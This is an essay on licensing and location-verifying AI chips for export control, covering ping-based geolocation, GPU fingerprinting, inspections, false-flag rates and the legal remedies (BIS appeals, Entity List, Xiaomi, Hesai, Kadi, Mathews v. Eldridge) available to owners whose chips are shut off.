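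A bad reading can have many innocent causes. Firewalls usually block outside pings, and some internet providers route domestic traffic through another country. The outline recommends comparing readings over hours or days, flagging a chip only when a consistent pattern appears, and then examining the network route or asking the internet provider. Repeating the readings helps with temporary faults, but not when an owner's traffic always takes the same detour, because the reading will be wrong every day.

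An owner who is shown this kind of evidence can check it. In the outline's design, each landmark signs its distance estimates, so the owner can have an engineer look for the detour and ask for a retest from a nearer landmark. Petrie and colleagues describe a more private version, in which a secure device measures its own distance and reports only that it is in an allowable area. An accused owner then has less evidence to use in their defense, unless the device also keeps its readings.

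A chip in a crate can't respond to a ping, so the method can't detect diversion (moving a legally sold chip to a user or country not authorised to have it) between the port and the data centre. It also doesn't work on chips that an owner deliberately keeps offline, which offline licensing was meant to allow. If an issuer required a ping before every renewal, owners could no longer keep their chips offline.

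Cost is a small obstacle to checking a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, which is $25 to $125 per chip per year across 100,000 chips. In September 2026, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends a ping system supplemented by a small number of inspections. An issuer that can stop chips would also have to account for the harm its false alarms do to lawful owners.

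### Which chip is answering

Location verification depends on attestation, the chip's signed report on itself. A valid signature shows that something holding the chip's secret key produced the report, but not who is renting the chip or why.

It also doesn't prove that the key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the feature that protects these keys to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped smuggler might extract the key, leave it on a decoy in Kuala Lumpur and ship the chip to China, and every ping would then wrongly indicate that the chip was still in Kuala Lumpur.

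Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to read and raise a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, and that order serves as a fingerprint. The server picks a new starting number each time, so an old answer won't work. They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, running it ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

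This is promising, but 24 chips is a small sample. Tee and Happel say that larger fleets would probably need more measurements, and that researchers still need to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature. Until they do, a lawful chip might fail the check because its data hall was hot. Timing is also a problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If a smuggler could make the program run just 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to move the chip 2,900 km away without delaying its reply.

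An owner can answer doubts about a signature by having the chip sign something new in front of an inspector. A failed fingerprint test would be harder to contest. Tee and Happel developed their test by trial and error because the chip's inner workings are proprietary, so even an honest expert might be unable to explain why a particular chip failed it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working system. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, it launched in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. The customer installs a program that collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. Before the release, TRT World reported that the tool would estimate a chip's location using its built-in security functions and the delay in its replies to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia told Reuters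 that the tool could show which country a chip was in.

Nvidia's chip-tracking tool was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Commerce Department could then audit which chips those providers have and where. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would also check customers' sites after delivery.

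This gives an issuer far more evidence than shipping papers do, but almost all of it comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, writes the program, runs the servers and keeps the timing records. If Nvidia reported a customer, it would be the main witness, and the customer would need Nvidia's server records to defend itself. CBS News and TRT World report no error rate. A smuggler won't install the program on a stolen chip, so the suspicious chips are the ones that never report. Noticing them requires a reliable list of every chip sold and its current owner.

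### What an inspector can see

An inspector in the data centre can count the chips and read their serial numbers, but replicas could pass both checks. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set up non-working replicas of the servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check credentials in advance and confirm that the equipment works, and they suggest that a powered-on chip attest to its identity. Inspection by video is cheaper but easier to fake, so the auditor has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking someone to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

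Inspections can also cast suspicion on an honest owner. US export records show how many chips a company has received over the years, which may not match what it has now, partly because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. The centre physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and an inspector with a year-old list would find about 45 of the listed chips missing.

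In another of their highly rated checks, the regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a place such as the nearest US embassy. If an owner has moved 2% of a large fleet abroad, 50 random requests have a 64% chance of including at least one missing chip, and 150 have a 95% chance. A lawful owner can prove innocence by producing the requested chips, but the deadline has to allow for late couriers and for chips that have gone back to the maker.

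### Who owns it and who rents it

An issuer has to rely on documents to identify the people behind a chip. Sellers already run "know your customer" checks, and Avellar and Grunewald would require deeper ones in high-risk cases. The seller would record the buyer's registration number, its owners and their shares, its directors, and the chips' address and intended use, then screen the names against US lists of restricted parties.

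Such records can reveal links that a smuggler meant to hide. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. But an ownership chart doesn't show that any chips reached China. A chart with no suspicious links may only mean that the front company is well disguised or the database is out of date, which is why Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks "medium". They also treat the checks as a screen before a sale, since the buyer's owners or customers may change afterward.

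Compute providers face the same problem with their tenants. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, location checks will correctly show that the chips haven't moved. Only customer-identity records can show who is using them. In July 2026 US export rules did not directly cover cloud access, though BIS could attach conditions to a chip export. CBS News reported that by the end of November Nvidia was implementing new Commerce Department rules on remote access. A provider can check a tenant's registration and payment details, but probably can't discover a secret investor three companies up the ownership chain. If the issuer acts on such a link, the tenant can dispute it with company records if it learns which link the issuer means. The provider, whose chips are at stake, may have no way to check the link.

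### What the chips compute

A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing each customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit that works it out from allocation logs and bills:

$$\text{operations}=\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times\text{seconds}\times\text{number of chips}$$

Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, they will have used about 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 40% utilisation and about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 60%. Where a provider can't measure utilisation, the method lets it assume a default figure. If the legal limit were 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the customer would be counted as over it with a default of 60%, but not with a default of 40%.

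It is also hard to infer a customer's purpose from the total. Avellar and Grunewald note that weapons research may not need an exceptional amount of computing, and that a customer could split a large job among several providers. A declared purpose can be compared with a company's line of business. Heavy use by a small biology laboratory would raise a question, though the laboratory might have a new grant. Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison "low" because a front company can choose a business that would explain its usage. The provider can check the usage figures against its own logs, but a customer can check them only if it kept logs or the provider shares its own.

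### How often a good test accuses the wrong owner

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations when few chips are diverted. Suppose there are 100,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers, and smugglers have diverted 2% of them. A test catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These rates are invented for the example.) It flags 1,900 of the 2,000 diverted chips and 980 of the 98,000 lawful ones, so the share of flags that are wrong is

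$$\frac{980}{1{,}900+980}\approx 34\%$$

The same test does much better or worse if the amount of smuggling changes.

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | Lawful chips flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 190 | 998 | 84% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that tens of thousands of chips are smuggled each year. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months. Infobae reports that Nvidia called the diversion found so far insignificant. The less smuggling there is, the less a flag should count, so anyone who agrees with Nvidia should be especially slow to stop a chip because of one. Owners who install tracking software are also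 probably more honest than average, which puts their fleets closer to the bottom row.

Frequent testing makes this worse. With a test at each of 54 renewals a year and independent errors, about 42% of lawful chips would get at least one false flag in a year. Requiring a second failure helps a lot if the two errors are unrelated: 1,805 diverted chips and only about ten lawful ones would fail twice, so 0.5% of the double flags would be wrong. But if half of the false flags come from firewalls and unusual network routes that are still there for the second test, 490 lawful chips would fail again and 21% of the double flags would be wrong. A different kind of check, such as asking the user to produce the chip, would help more than another ping. Errors will also cluster, because one badly configured firewall can cause every chip in a building to be flagged.

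### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that buys from Nvidia. US authorities are criminally investigating whether it smuggled chips to China, Infobae reports, citing NBC News. The FBI is also looking into reports that a former Megaspeed executive had links to the Chinese government.

Neither the diversion allegation nor the spying allegation has been proved, and nobody has publicly admitted to any diversion. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent press reports had raised more questions and Nvidia would keep investigating. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, the US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether the former executive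 was a spy.

Huang also said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. That could be true even if some of the chips were in China, and it is carefully worded to fit the test that US law sets for sellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a chip maker isn't responsible for what a reseller does later unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the goods. The chip maker must inquire if it sees warning signs, and it can't avoid liability by deliberately not finding out.

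A licence issuer could check much of the smuggling allegation within days. It could take a random sample of the serial numbers sold to Megaspeed and ask for those chips to reply quickly to nearby landmarks, or to be produced for inspection. Even if every chip was in place, checking them wouldn't show whether the executive had worked for a foreign state, and proof of that work wouldn't show that chips had moved. The issuer couldn't wait for the prosecutors, because it would have to decide about 54 renewals during a year-long investigation.

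### Who has to prove what

The seller's "knowledge" test is the nearest thing in current export practice to a standard of proof for chip licensing, although it is used to decide whether a seller is to blame for a sale, not whether a buyer may keep using what it bought. Its rule that a warning sign creates a duty to look further, but doesn't count as a finding of guilt, is worth copying.

Courts in civil cases often ask whether something is more likely than not. That standard would work poorly for refusals that rest on a single flag, because the outcome would depend on the smuggling rate, which nobody knows. In the 2% example, a flagged chip has a 66% chance of being diverted, so every flag would meet the standard, including all 980 false ones. If only 0.2% of chips were diverted, the chance would be 16%, and no flag would meet it.

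Licensing puts the burden of proof on the owner by default, because the chip stops unless the issuer acts. This may be fair up to a point for claims about location, since an honest owner can usually get a fast reply from a nearby landmark server or mail in a chip, while the issuer can't get into the building. The issuer should first say which chips it doubts and why. But neither a cloud company nor its customer can prove that the customer has no hidden backer, so the issuer should have to prove that there is one.

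Secret evidence makes the imbalance worse. An intelligence agency may tell the issuer that certain chips are in Shenzhen but refuse to let the owner know how it found out. The issuer can often test this claim openly by asking the owner to produce those chips, along with a few others chosen at random to protect the source. If the owner produces them, the tip was wrong or out of date. A secret report that an investor works for a foreign army can't be tested this way. The owner can't answer it without knowing at least who and what it concerns, and an issuer that won't disclose that much should not treat the report as proof. How much more a court could force the issuer to disclose depends on the country.

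### What a flag can justify

One flag justifies an inquiry, during which the issuer should keep renewing the normal licence. It can repeat the test from another landmark, ask for a fresh attestation and let the owner explain. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests gathering readings over hours or days, which fits easily within a licence that lasts about a week.

If the readings stay suspicious, the issuer could move to short licences of a day or two while it sends an inspector or asks for chips. Short licences restrain the owner only if it has no large stock of reserve licences. Cutting off every flagged chip during a two-week inquiry instead would, in the 2% example, deny smugglers 26,600 chip-days (1,900 chips for 14 days) and lawful owners 13,720, or about one lawful chip-day for every two taken from smugglers. With 0.2% diverted, lawful owners would lose more than five chip-days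 for every one taken from smugglers. Short licences avoid that loss but let smugglers keep running their chips for up to two more weeks.

A refusal needs evidence that would be hard to explain innocently. A fast, authenticated reply to a landmark inside a forbidden country would be enough. So would dummy servers in the racks, or an owner's failure to produce the chips after fair notice, with no repair record to account for them. Such evidence justifies a refusal only for the chips it concerns, and extending the refusal to the rest of the fleet needs proof that the owner was involved. *Location Verification for AI Chips* allows for chips that slow down or shut off automatically after failed checks, but only once thorough testing has established the system's accuracy and security. Published tests on AI chips have not yet come close to meeting that standard.

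## What export and sanctions law offers a refused user

No law yet provides a procedure for a chip owner to contest the loss of a chip licence on weak evidence. If the United States introduced such licences, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be the likely issuer. Congress has taken an interest in chip sales, for instance through the AI Overwatch Act, but unless it wrote new rules, BIS would probably treat a refused chip owner much as it treats a refused exporter. Its existing rules mostly concern goods that haven't yet been exported, and many of them work badly for chips that are already running.

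### Refusing or revoking an export licence

*Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation on licence applications, gives BIS 90 calendar days to decide an application or refer it to the president. Time spent checking the foreign recipient or seeking assurances from its government doesn't count towards the 90 days, so the wait can be longer. If the recipient's government obstructs the check, BIS also takes that into account, which may hurt a buyer who did nothing wrong.

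When BIS intends to refuse an application, it must write to the applicant within five days of deciding. The letter must state the legal basis, any changes that might get the application approved, and the name of an official who can discuss the decision. It must also give the specific reasons, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant that it has changed its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal.

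This is a decent procedure, and a chip owner with a good answer to the accusation might never need to appeal.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review applications. A department that doesn't send a reasoned recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Under joint licensing of chips, a member's silence would count as a refusal. Regulators could copy the export rule only if somebody held a spare key and could sign for the silent member.

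If the departments disagree, they can escalate the case through three committees to the president. The first committee has 14 days to decide, and the next two have 11 days each. Only departments can escalate a case. The applicant may speak at an open session of the first committee, but then must wait for the decision.

A refused user appeals to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the same agency that issued the refusal. BIS's *Part 756* allows an appeal by any person "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action, and BIS must receive it within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The Under Secretary may hold an informal hearing, may consider any relevant document BIS has, and must give a written decision with reasons "within a reasonable time", which the rule doesn't define in days. The refusal stays in force during the appeal unless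 the Under Secretary grants a stay.

A company that already holds a licence has less protection than one that is applying. Export licences generally last four years, but BIS may suspend or revoke any of them without notice, and may order a shipment already at sea to unload or turn back. This is harsh, but it makes sense for cargo, because an exporter given notice could ship everything before the licence ended. The holder can appeal afterwards under the same 45-day rule.

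A stronger measure available to BIS is the temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from some or all trade in US goods. *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lets an Assistant Secretary issue one after hearing only from BIS. BIS must show that the order is needed to prevent an "imminent" violation, which can mean one that is likely rather than one that is about to happen. A past violation that was deliberate and covert can be enough to show this. An order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it repeatedly, for up to a year at a time where apparent violations continue.

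To renew the order, BIS must apply at least 20 days before it expires. The company's answer is due seven days before expiry, and it can insist on a hearing. The company can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge outside BIS. The judge has ten working days to recommend a result and the Under Secretary has five more to decide, so an appeal takes about three weeks, during which the order stays in force. These are still the best deadlines in the export rules. Oddly, a company suspected of an imminent violation gets a faster answer than an ordinary applicant.

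Signing a chip licence for a company under a temporary denial order might count as a forbidden dealing with that company. If it did, the order would stop all of the company's chips as their licences ran out, including those unrelated to the suspected violation.

### Getting off the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that generally can't receive US exports without a special licence, and BIS often reviews applications for one with a presumption of refusal. To add a name, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the entity is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. The list would be convenient for an issuer of chip licences, which could refuse every owner named on it.

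The End-User Review Committee controls the list. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury have seats. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds an entry by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one.

To see how much this matters, suppose that four departments vote on a company that is on the list by mistake, and that each independently recognises the mistake 90% of the time. (The 90% is invented.) If three votes were enough to remove it, the company would succeed in about 95% of cases. With unanimity, the chance is

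$$0.9^4\approx 0.66$$

or 66%. A third of wrongly listed companies would stay on the list because at least one department got it wrong.

The veto can be overturned. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, reproduced in full on the customs reference site CustomsMobile, lets any dissatisfied department take the vote to the higher committees used for export licences, which decide by majority. A company with three departments on its side could therefore still win if one of them chose to escalate the case, but the company can't escalate it itself.

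A listed company can ask for removal at any time, and has had an explicit right to do so since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) amended its rules. The committee should vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the request, unless all its members agree to postpone. The committee's decision is final, and the company can't appeal it to the Under Secretary.

| Decision | Warning beforehand | Owner's chance to answer | Does an appeal suspend it? |
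|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an export licence | Yes, by letter | 20 days to respond, then 45 to appeal | Only if the Under Secretary grants a stay |
| Revoking an export licence | Not required | 45 days to appeal | Only if the Under Secretary grants a stay |
| Temporary denial order | Not required for the first order | At each renewal, or by appeal at any time | No |
| Entity List | Not required | A request for removal at any time | No appeal to the Under Secretary |

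The time it takes to be removed from the list varies widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) removed Arrow China Electronics Trading with effect from 10 November 2025, about a month after the entry for a related Arrow company in Hong Kong. The committee had received information on how the businesses were connected, and the companies had promised better export compliance. The Hong Kong company stayed on the list. By contrast, Commerce listed Changji Esquel, a textile company, in July 2020, and more than a year later its parent said the US government could give no concrete timeline for taking it off, according to the trade news site Just Style.

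Arrow's quick removal is reassuring because it shows that officials can act fast when they want to. But a licensed chip would have stopped working long before the removal, unless its owner held reserve licences.

### How far US courts will look

People who think a US agency has treated them wrongly usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack enough evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS gets most of its powers, exempts nearly everything BIS does under it from this review.

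Changji Esquel's case shows how much the exemption matters. The company runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and Commerce had listed it for using forced labour, which it denied. It asked the courts for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the listing while the case went on. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, denied the injunction.

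Without the APA, the company had to argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. It had to show that the bar on review was implied rather than express, that it had no other procedure for review, and that Commerce had plainly broken a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. Katsas, quoting an older judgment, called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The court found no such prohibition. It also declined to examine whether Commerce had the "specific and articulable facts" its own regulation required, because *ultra vires* review doesn't cover mistakes of fact.

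Most chip owners would dispute only the facts. They would argue, for example, that the chips are in Kuala Lumpur, that the ping took an unusual route, or that the missing machines went back to the manufacturer. A court that won't review the facts can't resolve these disputes.

The phone maker Xiaomi did much better a year earlier because the APA applied. In January 2021 the Department of Defense put it on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) describes the department's case as a two-page memo based on two facts. Xiaomi's chief executive had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and the company planned to invest in 5G and AI. In the memo, the department misquoted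 the statute and never explained how these facts made Xiaomi an affiliate of the Chinese military.

The judge found that the decision was poorly reasoned and had too little evidence behind it, and held that Xiaomi didn't meet the legal definition. He also doubted that an important security interest was at stake, since the government could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state. He suspended the prohibitions on 12 March, three days before they were due to take effect.

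If that memo had supported an Entity List entry, the court in *Changji Esquel* would not have weighed its evidence, and Xiaomi might well have lost. The difference was largely due to the statute the government used, so it would matter a great deal to a chip owner whether Congress put chip licensing inside the Export Control Reform Act or in a new law that left the APA in place.

Xiaomi also had time to seek an injunction before any restrictions took effect. The department listed the company 60 days before the first restrictions began, and the court granted the injunction 42 days after Xiaomi sued. If an off-switch had worked immediately, Xiaomi would have had to ask the court to undo the damage rather than prevent it.

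#### The constitutional claim

Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so an owner whom the APA doesn't help may still be able to argue that the government took property or liberty without due process. Two August 2026 decisions on a successor to the list that had included Xiaomi illustrate what this argument can achieve.

The Department of Defense listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024. In October it withdrew that decision and listed Hesai again the same day, without first showing it the evidence. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held for the appeals court that this was unconstitutional. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and disqualified it from certain government contracts, which together were enough to require due process. The department should have given Hesai the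 unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, at least in writing, before making a final decision.

The department argued that Hesai hadn't shown what it would have said or why that would have mattered. The court rejected this argument because nobody could know how a company would have answered evidence it hadn't seen. But Hesai won only the right to a proper procedure. By then it had been on the list for two and a half years, and the department had put it on a new list in June 2026.

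Four days earlier, Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. DOD*, had rejected a similar due process claim from the drone maker DJI. DJI argued only that the listing broadly prevented it from pursuing its business, which it couldn't show because it still led the world drone market. It mentioned its exclusion from defence contracts but did not base the claim on that exclusion. A chip owner shouldn't need either theory if its own chips have stopped working, because property is the most familiar interest that due process protects.

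DJI did win a point on secret evidence. The department had blacked out its entire explanation for one finding, and the lower court upheld that finding using reasons from elsewhere in the record. The appeals court ruled that judges can't supply reasons on an agency's behalf. It sent the case back so that the lower court could read the classified version and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access. Under Part 756, BIS may likewise show classified evidence to a court without showing it to the other side. This gives an owner some protection, because the judge knows the accusation, but the judge won't know how the owner would have answered it.

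### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

European courts examine the facts more closely. Their leading cases concern Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council placed on its al-Qaida sanctions list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets to comply. It gave him no evidence and no hearing, and argued that its courts couldn't question a measure that carried out a Security Council decision.

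In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. It annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because the EU had violated his rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and to property, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the court upheld the annulment of the new listing. It ruled that the authority must prove its reasons for a listing if the person disputes them, and that at least one reason must have a solid enough factual basis to support the listing by itself. The authority may withhold secret material if it has good reason to, but the court must then take into account how little the person could say in reply.

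*Kadi* would suit chip licensing well because it places the burden of proof on the authority imposing a restriction. An issuer that refused a European data centre on the basis of a single ping would have to show that the ping justified the refusal. The court also accepted that a first asset freeze may come without warning, since the owner could otherwise move the money. But Kadi waited almost 12 years for the final judgment, and by then the UN had already removed him from its sanctions list.

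Kadi left the UN list in October 2012 through the Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in 2009 for people on the al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and two more in discussion with the petitioner, then recommends keeping or removing the name. These periods can be extended. A recommendation to remove takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the person on the list or a member refers the question to the Security Council.

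The UN committee's voting rule reverses the Entity List's. One department's objection can keep a company on the US list, whereas one member's support is normally enough to remove a person from the UN list after a favourable report. If a treaty body ever held the chip-signing key, its founders would do well to copy the UN default, so that members would have to restore the licence if they couldn't agree.

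By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed around 90 cases, and roughly two-thirds had ended in removal. This suggests that an outside reviewer finds many names that the committee would otherwise have left on the list. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of the whole list was wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also asks whether a listing is justified now, so some petitioners may once have belonged on the list.

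However, the office serves only that one sanctions list, it can't force a government to share intelligence, and a petitioner can't appeal its recommendation to a court. The post was also vacant from August 2017 to July 2018. A similar vacancy in chip licensing could harm an owner who needed a new licence within a week.

### A sale that doesn't happen and a machine that stops

BIS's export procedures would be tempting to use for chip licences because they would need very little redrafting, but a refusal would have different effects. When BIS refuses an export, the seller keeps the goods and may find another buyer, and the would-be buyer loses nothing it owned. An owner whose chip licence isn't renewed has already paid for the chips, built a hall for them and promised their output to customers.

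Delay does more harm in a chip appeal than in an export appeal. Goods held during an export appeal sit in a warehouse and everyone stays roughly where they were, but a chip owner's equipment sits idle, its tenants leave, and the owner may be out of business by the time it wins. A rule that an appeal doesn't suspend the decision is therefore fairly mild for an exporter, but may decide the outcome for a chip owner before the appeal ends.

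Chip licences also involve more decisions, since a four-year export licence covers the same time as about 215 chip licences of 6.8 days each. BIS has to act to end an export licence early, so the holder would at least have a decision to appeal. The chip issuer can end an owner's authorization at any renewal by not issuing the next licence. The 45-day appeal period in Part 756 runs from the date on a written notice, so an owner who never received the next licence file would have no date to count from. The same regulation defines agency action to include a "failure to act", but only in the part about evidence in court.

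Under the APA, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence remains valid until the agency decides. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from this and other APA provisions. Even if Congress removed the exemption, the chip would halt when its meter reached zero, even though the licence was still legally valid. To keep the chip running, the statute would also have to require the issuer to send a working licence file.

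The government has a reasonable answer to the property argument. Someone who buys a chip that runs only with a licence probably knew about that condition and may have paid less because of it. Drivers, similarly, have no permanent right to a driving licence. This answer has some force if the condition was printed in the sales contract, but much less if the maker added it after the sale in a firmware update.

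American case law helps the owner here. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects it had bought near a US Navy site in Oregon. The government argued that Ralls had taken the risk by buying without first asking for clearance. The appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that Ralls owned the projects under state law and was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Garcia relied on that decision in *Hesai*. Ralls kept its right to be heard even though it knew the government might intervene, and a chip buyer could make the same argument, at least in the United States.

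### Weighing a shutdown under Mathews v. Eldridge

Due process sometimes allows the government to act before holding a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him an oral hearing. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it; and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Court ruled against Eldridge because he could respond in writing beforehand, the decision rested on fairly reliable medical reports, and he would get back pay if he won later.

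Suppose a cloud company in Texas rents out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each. A shutdown would cost it $48,000 a day in revenue, or $672,000 over two weeks, before counting customers who don't come back. It can't expect the government to repay it. The judge in *Xiaomi* granted an injunction partly because sovereign immunity kept the company from recovering its losses through damages. A company can usually bear a loss better than a disabled worker can, but its loss would be permanent, unlike Eldridge's.

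The risk of error depends on the accusation. In the earlier location-test example, 34% of flags were wrong when 2% of chips were diverted, and 84% were wrong when 0.2% were diverted. Such error rates make a shutdown without a hearing hard to justify. Extra procedure would help a great deal in these cases, since an owner can often clear up a false flag within days. It would help less when a customer is accused of having a secret backer, though the provider could still point out that the issuer has confused two companies with similar names.

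The public interest pulls the other way, and a small calculation shows what the argument is about. Let *w* be the chance that the owner is innocent, *c* the loss from stopping an innocent owner for a day, and *h* the harm from letting a guilty one run for a day. Keeping the chips on during the inquiry does less harm on average if

$$wc>(1-w)h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{c}<\frac{w}{1-w}$$

If *w* is 34%, the chips should stay on only if a day of smuggled computing does less than about half as much harm as a day of wrongful shutdown. If *w* is 84%, they should stay on unless it does more than about five times as much harm. Owners and security officials will disagree sharply about this ratio, *h*, and no court can measure it. But a government that wants to stop chips first should at least have to explain why it thinks *h* is high in this case.

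#### The case for speed and secrecy

Sometimes *h* is high. A company near the end of a dangerous training run might need only a few more days, and could then copy the finished model anywhere. No judgment can reverse that, whereas a wrongly stopped company can at least restart its chips. Telling a smuggler which serial numbers are under suspicion might also reveal who informed on it. And officials with access to intelligence may know things about a foreign military project that a judge would struggle to assess. Katsas explained that courts already defer to the executive on foreign policy and national security, and defer even more under *ultra vires* review.

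American courts let the government act first and hold the hearing afterwards when there is a particular need. *Hesai* cites two examples, the seizure of a yacht that its owner could have hidden or sailed away and the closure of a foreign mission at a tense moment in international relations. The Department of Defense claimed a similar need with Hesai, arguing that companies with advance notice could move assets into new entities or conceal their owners. When the court asked how this applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the department was interested in it, the department had no specific answer.

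The evasion argument is weaker still for a licensed chip. An owner can move a yacht to another harbour and keep using it, but a chip that has been moved still needs its next licence to run. After a warning, the owner can use whatever is left on the meter and any stored licences, but it could have done so without the warning. The issuer can also refuse to issue extra reserves once an inquiry begins. Giving notice therefore hampers the government least at an ordinary renewal, which is also when the owner most wants it.

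However, officials have a good case for stopping the chips first and hearing the owner within days if they have specific evidence that the owner might use its last week to do the most harmful work it has, destroy records, or try to free the chips from the licensing system. The Supreme Court accepted something similar in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), about a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test. New York could suspend his licence before a full hearing because it had good grounds and needed to keep racing honest, but the suspension was still unconstitutional because the law didn't assure him a prompt hearing afterwards. An appeal with no deadline, like the one to the Under Secretary, would have the same defect.

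The exception for secret evidence should be narrower. Under *Hesai*, a government must disclose only the unclassified evidence, so it can protect its informants and still tell an owner most of the accusations. This is harder when the whole case is secret, as with the blacked-out finding against DJI. A judge can read the file in private, but that takes time, so an issuer that relies entirely on secret evidence should expect to renew the licence for a short period meanwhile.

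### Who can bring the complaint

The owner has the clearest right to complain. Wherever it is based, it can appeal to the Under Secretary because it is "directly and adversely affected", as long as BIS is the issuer and Part 756 doesn't exclude the action. In court, it can point to a specific loss that a new licence would end, which meets most of the requirements for standing.

Owners abroad, who are the most exposed to a foreign off-switch, may also have the fewest ways to contest it. Standing lets them bring a case, but US courts have held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no due process rights there. A cloud company whose chips, customers and offices are all in Malaysia might therefore lose the argument that worked for Hesai, whose listing depended on its operating in the United States. The Export Control Reform Act would also prevent the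 company from suing under the APA, leaving only the *ultra vires* claim.

A cloud customer is in a worse position than its provider. If the chips stop, the start-up that rents 100 of them to design drugs is harmed only indirectly, through a provider that may not want to fight the regulator. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), elderly residents faced a move because the government had withdrawn their nursing home's approval for public funding. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. Cloud customers would probably do no better.

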